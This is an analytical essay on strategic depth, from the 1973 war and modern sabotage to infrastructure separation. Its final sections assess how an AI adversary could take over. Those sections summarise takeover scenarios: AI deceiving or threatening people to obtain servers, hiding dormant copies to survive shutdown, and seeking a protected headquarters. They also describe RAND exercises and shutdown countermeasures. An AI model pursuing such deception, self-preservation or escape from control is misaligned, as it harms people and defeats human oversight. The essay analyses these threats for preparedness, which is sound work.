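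### Two fronts, 6 to 9 October

The table combines CIA figures with those of Bar-Joseph.

| | Golan | Sinai |
|---|---|---|
| 6 October, 14:00 | 180 Israeli tanks face about 950 Syrian tanks | 300 Israeli tanks, nearly all away from the canal |
| Night of 6–7 October | Syrians break through in the south, and the first small reserve units arrive | Egypt has 100 tanks across by 21:00 |
| 7 October, early morning | The southern brigade has about 15 tanks left | Israel has 103 tanks left, facing 850 |
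| 7 October, midday | Syrian tanks enter the Israeli headquarters at Nafah as reserves reach it | Reserve units are arriving |
| 8 October | Reserve divisions counterattack and regain up to 17 km | Most of two reserve divisions are in place by midday, but their attack fails |
| 9 October | Syria's last big attack breaks down at about 10:00 | A second Israeli attack fails |

The Golan front was about 64 km long, and the area Israel held there was on average only 18 km deep. Around noon on 7 October, Syrian tank crews could see one of the bridges over the Jordan. Israeli reservists had reached the area only that morning. The Israeli army had stopped waiting to assemble whole units and sent each tank up to the Golan as soon as it had a crew, then grouped the tanks by radio on the way.

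If the call-up had started half a day later, the Syrians would probably have taken most of the Golan. Their mistakes also helped Israel. They spread out after breaking through, bypassed the Israeli hilltop forts and had almost no reserves left. Israel's regular troops had gained the time the reservists needed to arrive, but took heavy losses. The 7th Brigade started with 105 tanks and received ten more, but had 40 working by the morning of 9 October.

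Israel had more choice in Sinai, where the army could retreat without endangering any Israeli city. At 14:50 on 7 October, according to cabinet minutes in Ynet's *Dayan to Golda* (2010), Dayan told ministers that "the canal line is lost". The army drew up plans for a new line deep in the desert. The distance also let Israel deal with Syria first. That morning Dayan had called off an air attack on Egypt's anti-aircraft missiles and sent the aircraft north. The hurried raid on Syria's missiles destroyed one of 31 batteries, and Israel lost six aircraft.

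Israel never needed most of the depth that Sinai gave it. Egypt's president, Anwar Sadat, wanted a limited war that would force negotiations, and his troops stopped about 10 km beyond the canal, within range of their own anti-aircraft missiles. Syria planned to retake the Golan but not to cross into Israel proper. The reserves may therefore have saved the Golan, but it is less clear that they saved Israel itself, because neither attacker was trying to conquer it.

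The CIA found that three reserve armoured divisions reached the front in less than 72 hours, with most of their troops arriving within 48. If the call-up had begun two days before the Syrian attack, most of those troops would already have been on the Golan when it started.

The mobilization was also messy. Some tank units found their binoculars missing, and men fought beside crewmates they had never met. The divisions in Sinai arrived without their artillery, partly because the army had too few transporters. Reservists bound for the Golan had a much shorter journey, so the lack of depth made reinforcement easier as well as more urgent.

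### Losses

Bar-Joseph counts about 600 Israeli soldiers killed and 300 tanks and 34 aircraft lost in the first 30 hours. By the end of May 1974, after months of smaller clashes with Syria, 2,656 soldiers had died. Israel lost about 800 tanks and 102 aircraft in all, roughly 40 per cent of its prewar tanks and 30 per cent of its prewar combat aircraft.

Israel's enemies lost more tanks and aircraft than it did. Syria left 867 tanks in territory that Israel captured, and Egypt lost 200 to 250 in a single failed offensive on 14 October. The CIA puts Arab aircraft losses at 500 or more. Israeli workshops repaired many damaged tanks during the fighting, but not fast enough at first. By 9 October the army had sent about 700 tanks to Sinai, and only 300 were working.

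### Did the American airlift save Israel?

President Nixon ordered an airlift on 12 October. By then Israel's ammunition had nearly run out, according to the Israel State Archives' *The Families and Soldiers are Waiting for the Magic Word*. In *Nickel Grass*, Boyne (1998) accepts the description of it as "the airlift that saved Israel".

The dates don't support the claim that the American airlift saved Israel. Israel had stopped the Syrians by 9 October and pushed them back to the old line by the 10th. The first American cargo aircraft landed on 14 October, the day the Egyptian offensive failed. The GAO, the auditing agency of the US Congress, found in *Airlift Operations Of The Military Airlift Command* (1975) that military aircraft delivered 22,497 tons in all, but only 39 per cent of it, about 8,800 tons, before the ceasefire of 24 October. Most of the tanks and heavy guns came later still,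 and the GAO thought the few that came by air had no decisive effect.

*Anatomy of an airlift* gives a higher figure, 12,000 tons during the war. Some of the difference may be cargo on Israel's airliners, which carried 5,500 tons from the United States. The Americans also sent 36 Phantom fighter-bombers, which went into combat immediately.

The airlift probably affected Israel's willingness to attack more than its army's fighting strength. On 12 October the cabinet was leaning towards a ceasefire that would have left Egypt holding the east bank of the canal. Ministers put off the decision when a spy reported that Egypt was about to attack again. Three days later Israel crossed the canal and went on to surround Egypt's Third Army. Bar-Joseph reports that Israeli experts see little effect on the army's fighting strength, but he thinks the promise of resupply let the army use its remaining stocks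 more freely. A later chapter of the Pentagon history says American arms contributed heavily to the victory.

On this evidence, Israel would have survived October without the airlift, though the airlift improved the terms on which the war ended. In a longer war, Israel would have needed it, because the Soviet Union was resupplying Egypt and Syria.

### The call-up of October 2023

On 7 October 2023, fifty years and a day after the Yom Kippur attack, thousands of gunmen led by Hamas, the Islamist movement that ruled Gaza, broke through the border fence. They killed about 1,200 people and took 251 hostages. Israeli intelligence again had good information beforehand. The *New York Times* reported that officers had obtained a Hamas plan for such an attack more than a year earlier and judged it too ambitious for the group to carry out. Commanders discussed suspicious signs the night before the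 attack but did not put the border on full alert.

The call-up went very well. The army said it had mobilized 300,000 reservists within 48 hours, 50% more than the 200,000 available in 1973. Some reservists drove to the fighting before they were called up. But many of the villages under attack were within 5 km of the fence, and gunmen reached them in minutes. Most of the victims died on the first day, before organized reserve units could have helped.

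Hamas could not have conquered Israel, so its 2023 attack did not threaten the country's survival. But it tested Israel's warning more severely than the 1973 war had, because the Gaza border had no empty ground like the Golan, where a few regular troops could delay an attacker for a day by falling back. The war also confirmed that a long mobilization hurts Israel's economy badly. Output fell by about 5 per cent in the last quarter of 2023, partly because so many workers were in uniform, and around the new year the army began sending some brigades home to help the economy.

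### Fighting from stocks

Fast mobilization made up for most of the depth Israel lacked in 1973, but only because regular troops held the Golan for about a day. It could not compensate for the lack of warning, and it did nothing to increase production. By then Israel made missiles, guns and most types of ammunition, but it lost about 800 tanks in 19 days, as many as Soviet factories made in an average month in the second half of 1941. No country of three million people could have replaced them from new production during the war.

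Israel therefore fought with what it had stored, and then with supplies from American depots and factories that its enemies could not attack. This dependence gave the United States influence over Israel. According to *Anatomy of an airlift*, Nixon and his secretary of state, Henry Kissinger, had planned to ration arms partly to control Israel's strategy. In the last days of the war, Kissinger pressed Israel not to destroy Egypt's Third Army, and Israel later let non-military supplies through to the trapped troops.

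## Strategic depth when the attacker is already inside

In the wars described so far, most of the attacking force started outside the country and had to cross a border, a sea or a desert. When an attacker already has agents, weapons or software behind the front, the distance from the front to the capital gives the defender no extra time. Attackers have done a lot of damage this way in recent years, but they have rarely achieved a lasting defeat unless a larger force attacked soon afterwards.

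### The fifth column of 1940

The phrase "fifth column" comes from the Spanish Civil War, when a Nationalist general reportedly said that four columns of troops were marching on Madrid and a fifth, made up of supporters inside the city, would help them. In 1940 many people thought a similar force explained Germany's quick victories. William Bullitt, the American ambassador to France, blamed a Nazi and communist fifth column for the fall of the French government, and repeated the claim to senior officials in Washington that summer, according to The Jewish Press.

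Historians have found little basis for the fear of a fifth column. In his history of the war, Gerhard Weinberg dismissed the French fifth column as a myth. The Dutch explained their defeat for decades with stories about a fifth column and German breaches of the laws of war. According to the National Library of the Netherlands' *May days 1940*, it came as a shock when the historian Louis de Jong told a large audience how badly equipped and trained the Dutch army had been. De Jong had already compared the fear with the reality across Europe in *The German Fifth Column in the Second World War* (1956).

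On 10 May 1940 a few German soldiers disguised in Dutch uniforms captured the railway bridge at Gennep, and an armoured train crossed behind them. They were the advance party of an army waiting across the border, and could have achieved very little alone. In some places, fear of infiltrators did more harm than infiltration. Britain interned more than 20,000 German, Austrian and Italian residents that year, many of them Jewish refugees from the Nazis.

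### Drones launched from inside Russia

On 1 June 2025 Ukraine attacked four Russian air bases with small explosive drones that its security service had hidden in trucks inside Russia. One of the bases, Olenya in the Arctic, is about 1,800 km from Ukraine. Another truck caught fire and exploded on its way to Ukrainka, a base in the Far East, according to The Insider's *Caught in the “Spiderweb”*. The security service had spent about a year and a half preparing the operation, which it called Spiderweb.

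*June 1, 2025*, from Ukraine's security service (SSU), claims that 117 drones destroyed 41 aircraft. Independent estimates are much lower. *Russian Strategic Forces Suffer Twin Setbacks* (Liang, 2025) puts the loss at about a dozen, with eleven bombers and a cargo aircraft destroyed. A senior NATO official quoted in Meduza's *Ukraine’s ‘Spiderweb’ operation damaged 40 Russian aircraft, destroying at least 10–13* (2025) thought the drones had damaged 40 aircraft and destroyed 10 to 13 of those. The Ukrainian total therefore probably counts every aircraft hit.

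The Insider estimated that about a fifth of Russia's combat-ready bombers of the two types hit were out of service after the attack. Russia has not built one of those types, the Tu-95, since the early 1990s, so it can't replace the ones it lost. But the surviving bombers flew more missions after the attack than before it. Russia's raids on Ukraine also grew heavier, from an average of about 90 drones and missiles a day in January 2025 to 140 a day in August. At least 95 per cent of these were drones, which the bombers don't launch, so the total is a poor measure of the attack's effect on the bomber force.

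Russia moved many of its bombers to Ukrainka, around 8,000 km from the war, which lengthened a typical Tu-95 mission from four or five hours of flying to about 23. The Insider reports that the aircraft's engines should run for no more than 200 hours a year. At that limit, a bomber could fly 40 to 50 of the old missions a year but only eight or nine of the new ones. Ukrainian sources quoted in UNITED24 Media's *How Operation Spiderweb Forced Russia to Shift From Bombers to Ground-Launched Missiles* said in November that Russia had begun to rely less on its bombers. That would be consistent with the aircraft wearing out, though Ukraine had an interest in saying so.

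Spiderweb was therefore a single strike with expensive after-effects. Analysts at CEPA, a Washington research institute, think Ukraine could not easily repeat it, because it took more than a year to set up and Russia is now better prepared. Ukraine may have tried to do so. *Ρωσία* ("Russia") (Dimitratos, 2026) reports that in July 2026 the FSB, Russia's security service, said it had stopped large drone attacks on Ukrainka and another air base. If the FSB's claim is true, a distance of 8,000 km did not put the bombers out of reach of attackers inside Russia, and police work protected them better than distance did.

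### Iran in 2025 and 2026

Israel used a similar method twelve days after Spiderweb, but it had an air force ready to follow up. Early on 13 June 2025, about 70 people whom Israel had recruited in Iran and neighbouring countries attacked Iranian air defences and missile launchers with drones and missiles. Truck drivers who didn't know what they were carrying had brought in the weapon parts. Israeli officials told ProPublica that these attacks allowed their aircraft to bomb Iran repeatedly without losing a plane, and that Israel destroyed about half of Iran's 3,000 ballistic missiles and 80 per cent of its launchers. A fake message also drew senior commanders to a bunker, where an air strike killed 20 of them.

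These figures come from Israeli officials, who had reason to be proud of the operation. Iran kept firing missiles at Israel until a ceasefire after twelve days. RFE/RL's *12 Days Of War* notes that Iran's nuclear programme was damaged but not dismantled.

The war also showed Iran how deeply Israel had penetrated its security services, but Iran failed to fix this in the next eight months. On 28 February 2026 Israel and the United States attacked again and killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. Israel had hacked Tehran's traffic cameras years earlier, including some around his compound, according to a *Financial Times* report cited by Al-Monitor (2026). Spiderweb was hard to repeat because it revealed the method, but the Iranian case suggests that an attacker with many separate ways in can use some and keep the rest.

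Even killing the head of state did not bring down the government. Israel had predicted a rapid victory in which Iran's leaders would die, protests would follow and the regime would fall, according to Clingendael, a Dutch research institute. A ceasefire began on 8 April with the regime still in power. The New Arab's *Battered but not broken* (2026) reported that American officials thought Iran might still have up to 70 per cent of its prewar ballistic missiles. The fighting later resumed, and by late July Chatham House's *The wishful thinking behind the war with Iran* (2026) concluded that Iran had survived and that the United States had not met its main objectives.

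The attackers' access let them land two very effective opening blows, but they had no army on the ground to exploit the confusion, so Iran had time to appoint new leaders and keep fighting.

### Two cases where the damage lasted

Inside access helped Israel inflict a lasting defeat on Hezbollah, the Lebanese armed movement allied with Iran. In September 2024 Israel set off explosives it had hidden in pagers used by Hezbollah. Hezbollah counted 30 fighters and 12 civilians killed and more than 3,500 people injured, according to ProPublica. Within two weeks Israel had also killed Hezbollah's leader and sent troops into southern Lebanon, and in November Hezbollah accepted a ceasefire on poor terms.

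Russia's seizure of Crimea was quicker. In February 2014 it already had thousands of sailors and marines at the naval base it leased from Ukraine in Sevastopol. Troops without insignia occupied the regional parliament on 27 February, reinforcements arrived from Russia, and Moscow annexed the peninsula less than three weeks later. Ukraine's new government barely controlled its forces and decided not to fight.

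Hezbollah and Ukraine both faced a larger force before they could recover from the first shock. The timing condition in the first section still applies to an attack from inside, but the defender starts with much less time. These are only two cases, and Israel would have been far stronger than Hezbollah even without the sabotaged pagers.

### Airports and bases in 2026

Several incidents in 2026 did no physical damage but still had consequences. In August, German authorities found and defused a drone carrying explosives near a Ukrainian cargo plane at Leipzig/Halle Airport. The country's top security official called it a "new threat quality" (ABC7 Los Angeles, *Drone with explosive device found near Ukrainian plane at German airport*, 2026).

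In October the United States withdrew its B-1 bombers from RAF Fairford, an air base in western England, after British police arrested six men over a suspected plot, according to The Irish Times' *US withdraws bombers from RAF Fairford after suspected terror plot* (2026). Officials feared an Iranian drone attack, but Iran denied any involvement, according to The Jerusalem Post's *US removed B-1 bombers from UK base over Iranian drone threat*. The bombers could not use the base for a time, although nobody had attacked it.

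American officials now have the same worry about bases at home. Turse (2026) reports in *Pentagon Fears Drone Attacks on U.S. and Foreign Bases* that Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth told troops the Pentagon was strengthening every installation on American soil against "sabotage and drones".

### Volt Typhoon

Hackers can keep access to a country's infrastructure for years without using it. In February 2024, American security agencies and their allies said that Volt Typhoon, a Chinese state-sponsored group, had broken into the networks of American communications, energy, transport and water organizations. Their joint advisory, CISA's *PRC State-Sponsored Actors Compromise and Maintain Persistent Access to U.S. Critical Infrastructure*, reports that the group had been inside some networks for at least five years. China denies responsibility.

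The agencies were highly confident that the group was preparing to disrupt physical equipment in a crisis. It had taken little of the information that a spy would want, and after breaking in it mostly stayed quiet and made sure it could return. In one case it had reached a control system and could have moved to a second. The American transport security agency warned that such attacks could endanger people and slow the military's response to a war (TSA, 2024).

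Volt Typhoon has not caused any known disruption, so the damage it could do has not been measured. The agencies' interpretation of its purpose is plausible, but they inferred it from what the group did not steal. It is also hard to know how much of the group's access would work in an attack. Some of it has probably been lost already, since the agencies told operators how to look for intruders. An attacker who waits years to use its access risks the defender finding it first.

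### Separation

Against an attacker who is already inside, a country needs a different kind of depth. The nearest equivalent is separation, meaning the barriers and reserves that stop one failure from spreading and keep essential services going until engineers can repair them. It has four main parts:

- Isolated networks limit how much an intruder can reach from one way in.
- Manual operation lets staff run pumps, valves and switches by hand when they can't trust the computers.
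- Spare parts let engineers replace damaged equipment without waiting for a factory. Large transformers can take years to arrive.
- Stocks of water, fuel and other essentials give engineers time to restore service.

Suppose a town's water tank holds three days of normal demand, and an attack disables its pump controls for ten days. If staff can meet a share *m* of demand by operating the pumps manually, the tank lasts 3 ÷ (1 − *m*) days.

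| Share of demand supplied by hand | Days until the tank is empty |
|---|---|
| 0% | 3 |
| 40% | 5 |
| 70% | 10 |
| 80% | 15 |

The town needs to supply at least 70 per cent by hand to get through the ten days. Suppose ten such towns share one control network, and the region has enough engineers to repair two towns at a time. If the attacker disables all ten, the last two will wait 50 days. Even with 80 per cent manual operation, eight of the towns will run out of water. Separate networks would protect the other towns and reduce the demand on repair crews. If the attacker could reach only two towns, both would be working again by day ten.

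Manual operation has already worked in a real attack. On 23 December 2015, hackers who had been inside the networks of three Ukrainian electricity companies for months cut power to about 225,000 customers. Engineers drove to the substations and switched it back on by hand within about six hours. Restoring power might have taken much longer on a newer grid with fewer staff and no manual switches.

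Separation is sometimes a matter of luck. In 2017 malware wiped out most of the computers at Maersk, the Danish shipping company. The journalist Andy Greenberg found that the only surviving copy of some essential network data was in Ghana, where a power cut had disconnected a server before the attack. Maersk rebuilt its network in about ten days.

No network is perfectly isolated. The Stuxnet program damaged centrifuges at Iran's Natanz enrichment plant around 2010, although the plant's controls had no internet connection. Keeping systems separate also costs money every year, because companies give up the savings on staff and inventory that come from connecting them. Separation can also be hard for one country to achieve alone. Canada's cyber agency thought China posed less of a direct threat to infrastructure in Canada than in the United States, but that disruption in the United States would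 probably spread to Canada because the two countries' systems are so closely connected.

### RAND's Robot Insurgency exercise

RAND, an American research organization, has tested how officials might respond if the intruder were an AI system. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of an exercise called Robot Insurgency over two months beginning in spring 2025. Each run lasted two hours and had 11 to 14 players, 50 in all. About a third were current or former government officials, and the rest were analysts. They played the senior members of the National Security Council, who advise the president in a crisis.

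The exercise had two turns. In the first, a cyberattack on vehicles, drones, robots and infrastructure had killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and nobody knew who was behind it. In the second, a week later, the players learned that AI agents outside anyone's control had carried it out. The agents had spread around the world and were taking over factories, and they did not communicate or reveal what they wanted.

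The players spent much of the first turn trying to work out who was responsible, because each answer called for a different response:

| Suspected attacker | Response the players favoured |
|---|---|
| China | Treat it as an act of war and move to prevent Chinese action elsewhere, such as around Taiwan |
| Terrorists | Build a broad coalition, preferably including China |
| AI agents | Cooperate quickly with China to lock down networks |

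Mobilizing against China while asking for its help would be very difficult, so the players looked for steps that would be useful no matter who was responsible, such as strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure and isolating data centres that might be compromised.

The players mostly asked for ways to separate systems. In all four runs, they wanted to shut down infected machines and disconnect vulnerable infrastructure, but they didn't know which systems these were or whether the government could do it. Some thought shutdown switches would have to be physically built into machines, since an intruder might control the software. They also wanted backup systems for finance, food and health care. Players in one run pointed out that the agents would probably have compromised the telephone and internet networks that everyone needed to coordinate the response.

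Players in two runs disagreed about whether to tell civilians to destroy dangerous machines, because some feared that people would wreck equipment needed for the recovery. Many players thought an effective response might be nearly impossible once the agents had spread as far as they had in the second turn.

That last finding needs some caution because the designers wrote the agents' spread into the scenario, so the players did not have to show how the agents could have got that far. Nobody played the AI or tested whether a shutdown would have worked. The exercise is better evidence of how unprepared officials felt than of how such a crisis would end. It also fits with another RAND study, *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025), which warns that containment may fail if an AI system gains control of significant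 resources before anyone detects it. So before an attack, governments would have to build most of the separation the players wanted.

### Finding and fixing software flaws

Separation would matter less if software had fewer flaws for intruders to use. AI has made flaws much easier to find, but people still have to check each report, write and test a fix, and get users to install it.

Finding flaws faster helps the defender only if repairs speed up too. Suppose a team can fix 10 flaws a week but receives 50 valid reports a week. After ten weeks, it will have 400 unrepaired flaws. Attackers with similar AI systems could find some of the same flaws during that time.

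Formal verification can remove whole classes of flaws at once. Engineers write down exactly what a program must or must not do, then prove mathematically that it complies, and a computer checks every step. Unlike testing, which covers only the inputs someone tries, a proof covers every input within its stated limits. Doing this by hand is slow. Verifying seL4, a small operating system core, took 20 person-years.

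A power grid or a water company runs many programs, some of them old and without published source code, so formal proofs are unlikely to cover all of them soon. Each proof also covers only the properties that engineers chose to state. And verified software will still accept a correct password from the wrong person, and Volt Typhoon kept its access mainly by using valid logins.

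## Which of these conditions would hold against an AI adversary

An AI adversary here means one or more AI systems acting outside human control and trying to disempower people. Several writers argue that one could win before people had mobilized against it. Their argument is weakest on supply, the problem that wore down the German army in 1941. RAND's exercise assumed the worldwide spread of its AI agents.

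### The argument for a rapid takeover

Holden Karnofsky, then co-head of the foundation Open Philanthropy, published an early version in 2022, in Cold Takes' *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*. The best-known recent version is by Yudkowsky and Soares (2025), in *If anyone builds it, everyone dies*. Their arguments differ, but both need something like these five premises:

1. Companies build AI systems at least as good as skilled people at planning and research.
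2. These systems have aims that conflict with human control, and they work together.
3. They get hold of computers that people can't easily switch off.
4. They turn their abilities into physical power.
5. They do this before people can recognize the threat and respond.

On the first premise, Karnofsky's argument needs only AI systems about as capable as people, because there could be so many of them. Training a system takes far more computing power than running one copy of it. He assumed 10³⁰ calculations to train a human-level system and 10¹⁴ calculations per second to run it. The computing power used for training could therefore run one copy for 10¹⁶ seconds, about 300 million years, or some 300 million copies for one year. That is more than 100 times the number of people in the American armed forces and reserves. If each copy needed ten times as much computing power, there would be 30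 million. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, similarly expects training hardware to be able to run millions of copies, each working roughly 10 to 100 times as fast as a person. Yudkowsky and Soares are concerned with superintelligence, AI that surpasses people at everything, so their argument doesn't depend on the number of copies.

Karnofsky assumes the second premise to see what would follow. Yudkowsky and Soares defend it, arguing that a superintelligence would almost surely want something that killed people as a side effect. *If someone builds it, will everyone die?*, a review in The Argument, objects that they barely defend a further assumption, that nobody could soon build a superintelligence that answers questions honestly but has no long-term goals. A review in Lawfare also considers it an open question how hard it is to give AI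 the aims its makers intend.

For the third premise, Karnofsky imagines a hidden "headquarters" of property or servers that belong to people on paper but that the AI controls. The AI might get people to rent these by paying, deceiving or threatening them, or it might use a company's own servers while appearing to do the company's work. For the fourth premise, he suggests it could use this base to earn money, recruit more people, build robots and develop weapons. He calls these details speculative. In an illustrative story by Yudkowsky and Soares, an AI secretly causes a medical emergency that people then need its help to solve.

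The fifth premise is about speed. Karnofsky expects some warning signs but thinks they may not help, because rebels usually avoid hopeless attacks and move quickly once they see a chance to win. Yudkowsky and Soares think the AI would win easily, and compare the conflict to a chess program beating a human champion. Their organization, MIRI, reports that its research leaders would put the chance of extinction above 90 per cent if governments do not act aggressively soon.

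AISafety.info, an introductory website, explains the chess comparison by noting that nobody can predict a grandmaster's moves against a weaker player, but anyone can predict who will win. However, chess players start with equal pieces, and neither needs the other's pieces to keep playing. The reviewer in The Argument prefers to compare people with five-year-olds trying to trick a parent. That comparison also leaves out an AI's dependence on its opponents, since for now people run the power stations it would need.

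### An attacker without a rear

An invading army normally has a home country that feeds and arms it, but an AI adversary today would depend on its enemies for electricity, chips and repairs. AI Impacts, a research group, argues that an AI that killed everyone now would probably destroy itself too. AI chips last about five to seven years, and replacing them requires specialized firms in several parts of the world. Many engineers at these firms learned their work by experience and never wrote it all down.

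The AI would run short of electricity long before it ran short of chips. If chips last six years and their ages are evenly spread, half would still work three years after production stopped. A large power grid without staff could start failing within days. A few AI systems might survive on solar panels and salvaged chips and slowly rebuild with a handful of robots, but that could be enough only if no people were left to fight.

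*AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) lists five things that an advanced AI needs to survive and operate: data centres, networks, autonomous robots, production, and power generation and distribution. The AI would need all five to function worldwide, though some might be enough in one region. For the timing condition, these five are the AI's core, and people depend on most of them too. An AI that wrecked the grid to weaken people would also lose computing power. Its attack could culminate much as the German advance did if it destroyed what it needed faster than it could build replacements.

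AI Impacts considers several ways around this problem. The AI could learn every necessary skill first, but it would have to practise them, and people would notice it making chips or running a grid more easily than they would notice it lying. It could persuade or force people to keep working, but it would need large numbers of them in many countries. It might also not care whether it survived, although an AI with long-term goals usually would.

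These are good reasons to doubt a sudden extermination, but much weaker reasons to doubt a takeover that left most people alive and at work. Germany, for example, took a large share of occupied western Europe's output without replacing the workers.

### When AI could do without people

This weakness would disappear with what Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the AI evaluation group METR, calls self-sufficient AI. In her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence, she defines this as AI systems with enough machinery and industry to go on making copies of themselves indefinitely if every person died. The definition depends on what companies have built as well as what AI could do, so AI that could run a power station would not count if people were still running all the power stations. In early 2026, Cotra thought self-sufficient AI might exist within five years and was more likely than not within ten.

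The technology journalist Timothy B. Lee disagrees. In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, a debate with Cotra, he put the chance of this happening within 20 years at less than 10 per cent. His median estimate was 50 years, and he saw a 10 or 20 per cent chance that it would never happen.

Cotra and Lee disagree mainly about robots. Factories already make thousands or tens of thousands of humanoid robots a year, but the robots aren't very useful yet. Cotra thinks the main problem is the software, which is improving quickly. Lee thinks the bodies, especially the hands, are also far from good enough and cost too much to maintain. He had once expected sidewalk delivery robots to spread quickly because they already worked. Six years later the company behind them was much larger, but the robots were still not everywhere.

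Even with good robots, making enough of them would take time. Suppose factories make 10,000 in the first year and double their output every year.

| Years of production | Robots made in total |
|---|---|
| 7 | 1.3 million |
| 10 | 10 million |
| 14 | 160 million |
| 17 | 1.3 billion |

Cotra thinks an AI civilization of reasonable size would need millions of bodies, while Lee speaks of 100 million to a billion robots. On these assumptions, that difference alone accounts for up to ten years. The table also assumes that no robot wears out. If each one lasted only a week before needing replacement, reaching any given number in service would take almost seven years longer, so Lee's point about repairs matters about as much as his point about hands.

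He also doubts that AI would know enough. He thinks that if everyone in the semiconductor industry disappeared but left the machines and textbooks behind, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories. Cotra replies that companies will train AI on this work because automating it is profitable, and that more capable AI will learn unfamiliar tasks by trial and error.

Lee's examples are a good reason not to assume that a working prototype will soon be everywhere. But delivering lunch is a low-margin business, and companies have much more to gain from making additional AI chips. Cotra seems too confident about physical construction, and Lee seems too confident that past delays will continue once AI can do much of the engineering. Cotra also mentions that a superintelligence could do without ordinary robots by developing tiny, partly biological machines that reproduce themselves.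 Lee thinks this could take decades, but if it took months, most of the supply argument would fail.

An AI might need much less than full self-sufficiency to take over. Cotra guesses that AI currently depends on tens of millions of people, but nobody has counted them. Cotra and Lee agree that AI could direct unskilled workers through cameras and earpieces before robots could replace them. Lee thinks this might be possible a decade or more before robots could do the work, but that it would take tens of millions of people, because someone has to be at each mine and each broken cable. Cotra thinks thousands might be enough if there were also millions of robots. An AI could then manage with a fairly small group of people who were willing to help or afraid to refuse, and a strike by everyone else would not stop it.

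### Warning, distance and barriers

Poland and Israel could see enemy troops gathering. An AI adversary could prepare without moving troops, so people would have to look for other signs, such as AI systems copying themselves without permission or acquiring money and property. In her newsletter, Cotra suggests watching for steps towards self-sufficiency.

Such steps could look like ordinary business. Cotra expects companies to automate chip factories as soon as they can, because that would be faster and cheaper. An AI waiting to attack might only need to do its job well while people gave it more machinery to run. Israel had a similar problem in 1973, when Egypt's preparations looked like another military exercise. Even after an attack began, people might not know who was behind it, as players found in the exercise run by Smith and colleagues. Early warning would help only if governments were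 prepared to act on ambiguous evidence.

Distance would do little to slow the software, which can be copied across an ocean in minutes if there is a suitable computer at the other end. But heavy machinery, fuel and chips still have to be transported, and an AI trying to secure its own supplies would have to control mines, factories and ports on several continents. In 1941, distance gave the Soviet Union time while German supply lines grew longer. An AI adversary might start with supply lines that long and with people living along all of them.

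A sea barrier would help only against the physical part of an attack. Isolated networks would have to do the same job against software, but unlike the Channel, they would work only if people kept them isolated. The Argument reviewer doubts that people would follow even a perfect containment plan, given how readily they already run AI-written code on their own computers without checking it.

### Regeneration and sanctuary

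The Soviet Union survived by forming new divisions faster than it lost old ones. An AI adversary could replace its losses even faster, because copying itself takes only as long as transferring the files, provided a computer is free to run the copy. Deleting copies would achieve little while the AI had access to spare computers, so defenders would do better to take the computers away.

Gruetzemacher warns that an AI could survive a network shutdown by hiding dormant copies on ordinary consumer devices and restarting once people restored the networks. He therefore distinguishes containment, which stops the AI from operating freely, from neutralization, which removes it. Replacing the computers and networks would make people almost certain it was gone, but he doubts that governments would pay for this unless the damage was already close to existential.

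People would need to restore things such as clean computers and staff able to run essential services. They could use backups and reserves of trained workers, much as the Soviet Union relied on reservists. Both sides would take longer to replace hardware, because neither an AI adversary's data centres nor the large power transformers people depend on can be copied like software.

The United States built its wartime forces beyond the reach of enemy bombers, but an ocean would not protect a factory whose machines an AI could control through a network. A factory that people could run without outside network connections would be safer, at least until the AI had drones or other weapons nearby. But it would still need parts and materials from elsewhere, so a country would have to protect whole supply chains in this way.

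The AI would also need a place safe from attack. In Cold Takes, Karnofsky suggests that its headquarters could develop enough destructive power to make people reluctant to attack, as many small countries do today. An arrangement with a government might also protect it. Ukraine's suppliers were mostly safe in NATO countries because Russia feared a wider war, and the same fear could discourage governments from attacking an AI headquarters inside a nuclear-armed state. The AI would still need electricity and replacement chips there. If the host supplied them, the AI would have a rear area that other countries were reluctant to attack.

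### Readiness and the price of shutting things down

Since new factories would come too late in a rapid takeover, people would have to rely on what they had prepared, including the authority and equipment to disconnect systems. Gruetzemacher groups the possible measures into three classes:

| Class | Measures against an AI adversary | Cost to people |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Closer monitoring and isolation of systems in, at most, a single data centre | Limited |
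| 1 | Shutting down groups of data centres, parts of networks and autonomous robots | Severe disruption |
| 2 | Shutting down power and production across wide areas | Loss of food, water and medical services, probably affecting billions |

People might need only the first class of measures against an AI they caught early. If the AI had already spread through essential services, they might have to consider the third, and might hesitate until it was too late. Gruetzemacher therefore recommends preparing food, medicine and power supplies for a shutdown, which would save lives and make governments more willing to order one if needed.

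In *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, the RAND scientist Vermeer (2025) examined three emergency measures the United States might take alone and at short notice.

The most extreme option is to explode nuclear weapons in space so that electromagnetic pulses damage electronics on the ground. Vermeer estimates that covering a tenth of the world's land with strong pulses would take about 150 explosions. Even then, buildings might shield the computers inside them, and the damage to electricity supplies could be enormous. Other nuclear powers might also mistake the explosions for the start of a nuclear war and retaliate.

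Shutting down the internet would be less destructive but very hard to complete. The network has more than 1,000 exchange points and over 600 active or planned undersea cables, as well as satellites and private connections. The United States might have a better chance of disabling the directory that turns website names into numerical addresses, because nine of the directory's twelve main operators are based there. But an AI that had stored the addresses could keep communicating, while people, who need website names much more, would struggle to coordinate.

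The third option was to release other AI programs, either to use up the computing power the adversary needed or to hunt it down. Vermeer thinks this is more likely to work than the other options, but still very speculative. A program with enough freedom to beat the AI adversary might become an adversary itself. The defending programs' main advantage would be legal access to large data centres, while the adversary would have to steal its computing power.

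Vermeer concludes that existing technical tools are unlikely to work reliably, and that governments should coordinate before a crisis and try to prevent one. His assumptions make the outlook worse than it would be in many cases. He considered an AI that was likely to spread worldwide and could survive without human maintainers, and he left out local measures such as cutting power to known data centres, which he expects to work better where people know what to target. The study is therefore good evidence against waiting until only global measures remain, but weak evidence that people could not stop an AI that still needed them.

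People also disagree about how much of this preparation is feasible against superintelligence. *Hardening against AI takeover is difficult, but we should try* describes a more optimistic RAND paper, which argues that engineers can design practical safeguards for essential infrastructure. Defences that worked would also protect against people using AI to seize power, so they are worth building even if an AI adversary is unlikely. This doesn't show that they would work against an AI much more capable than their designers.

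### Outside help and the will to continue

Britain and China held out until stronger allies joined them, and Ukraine depended on foreign weapons. If an AI adversary attacked everywhere at once, people would have no ally outside the war. If it had reached only some countries, the others could still send equipment and engineers, though they might first cut their connections to keep it out.

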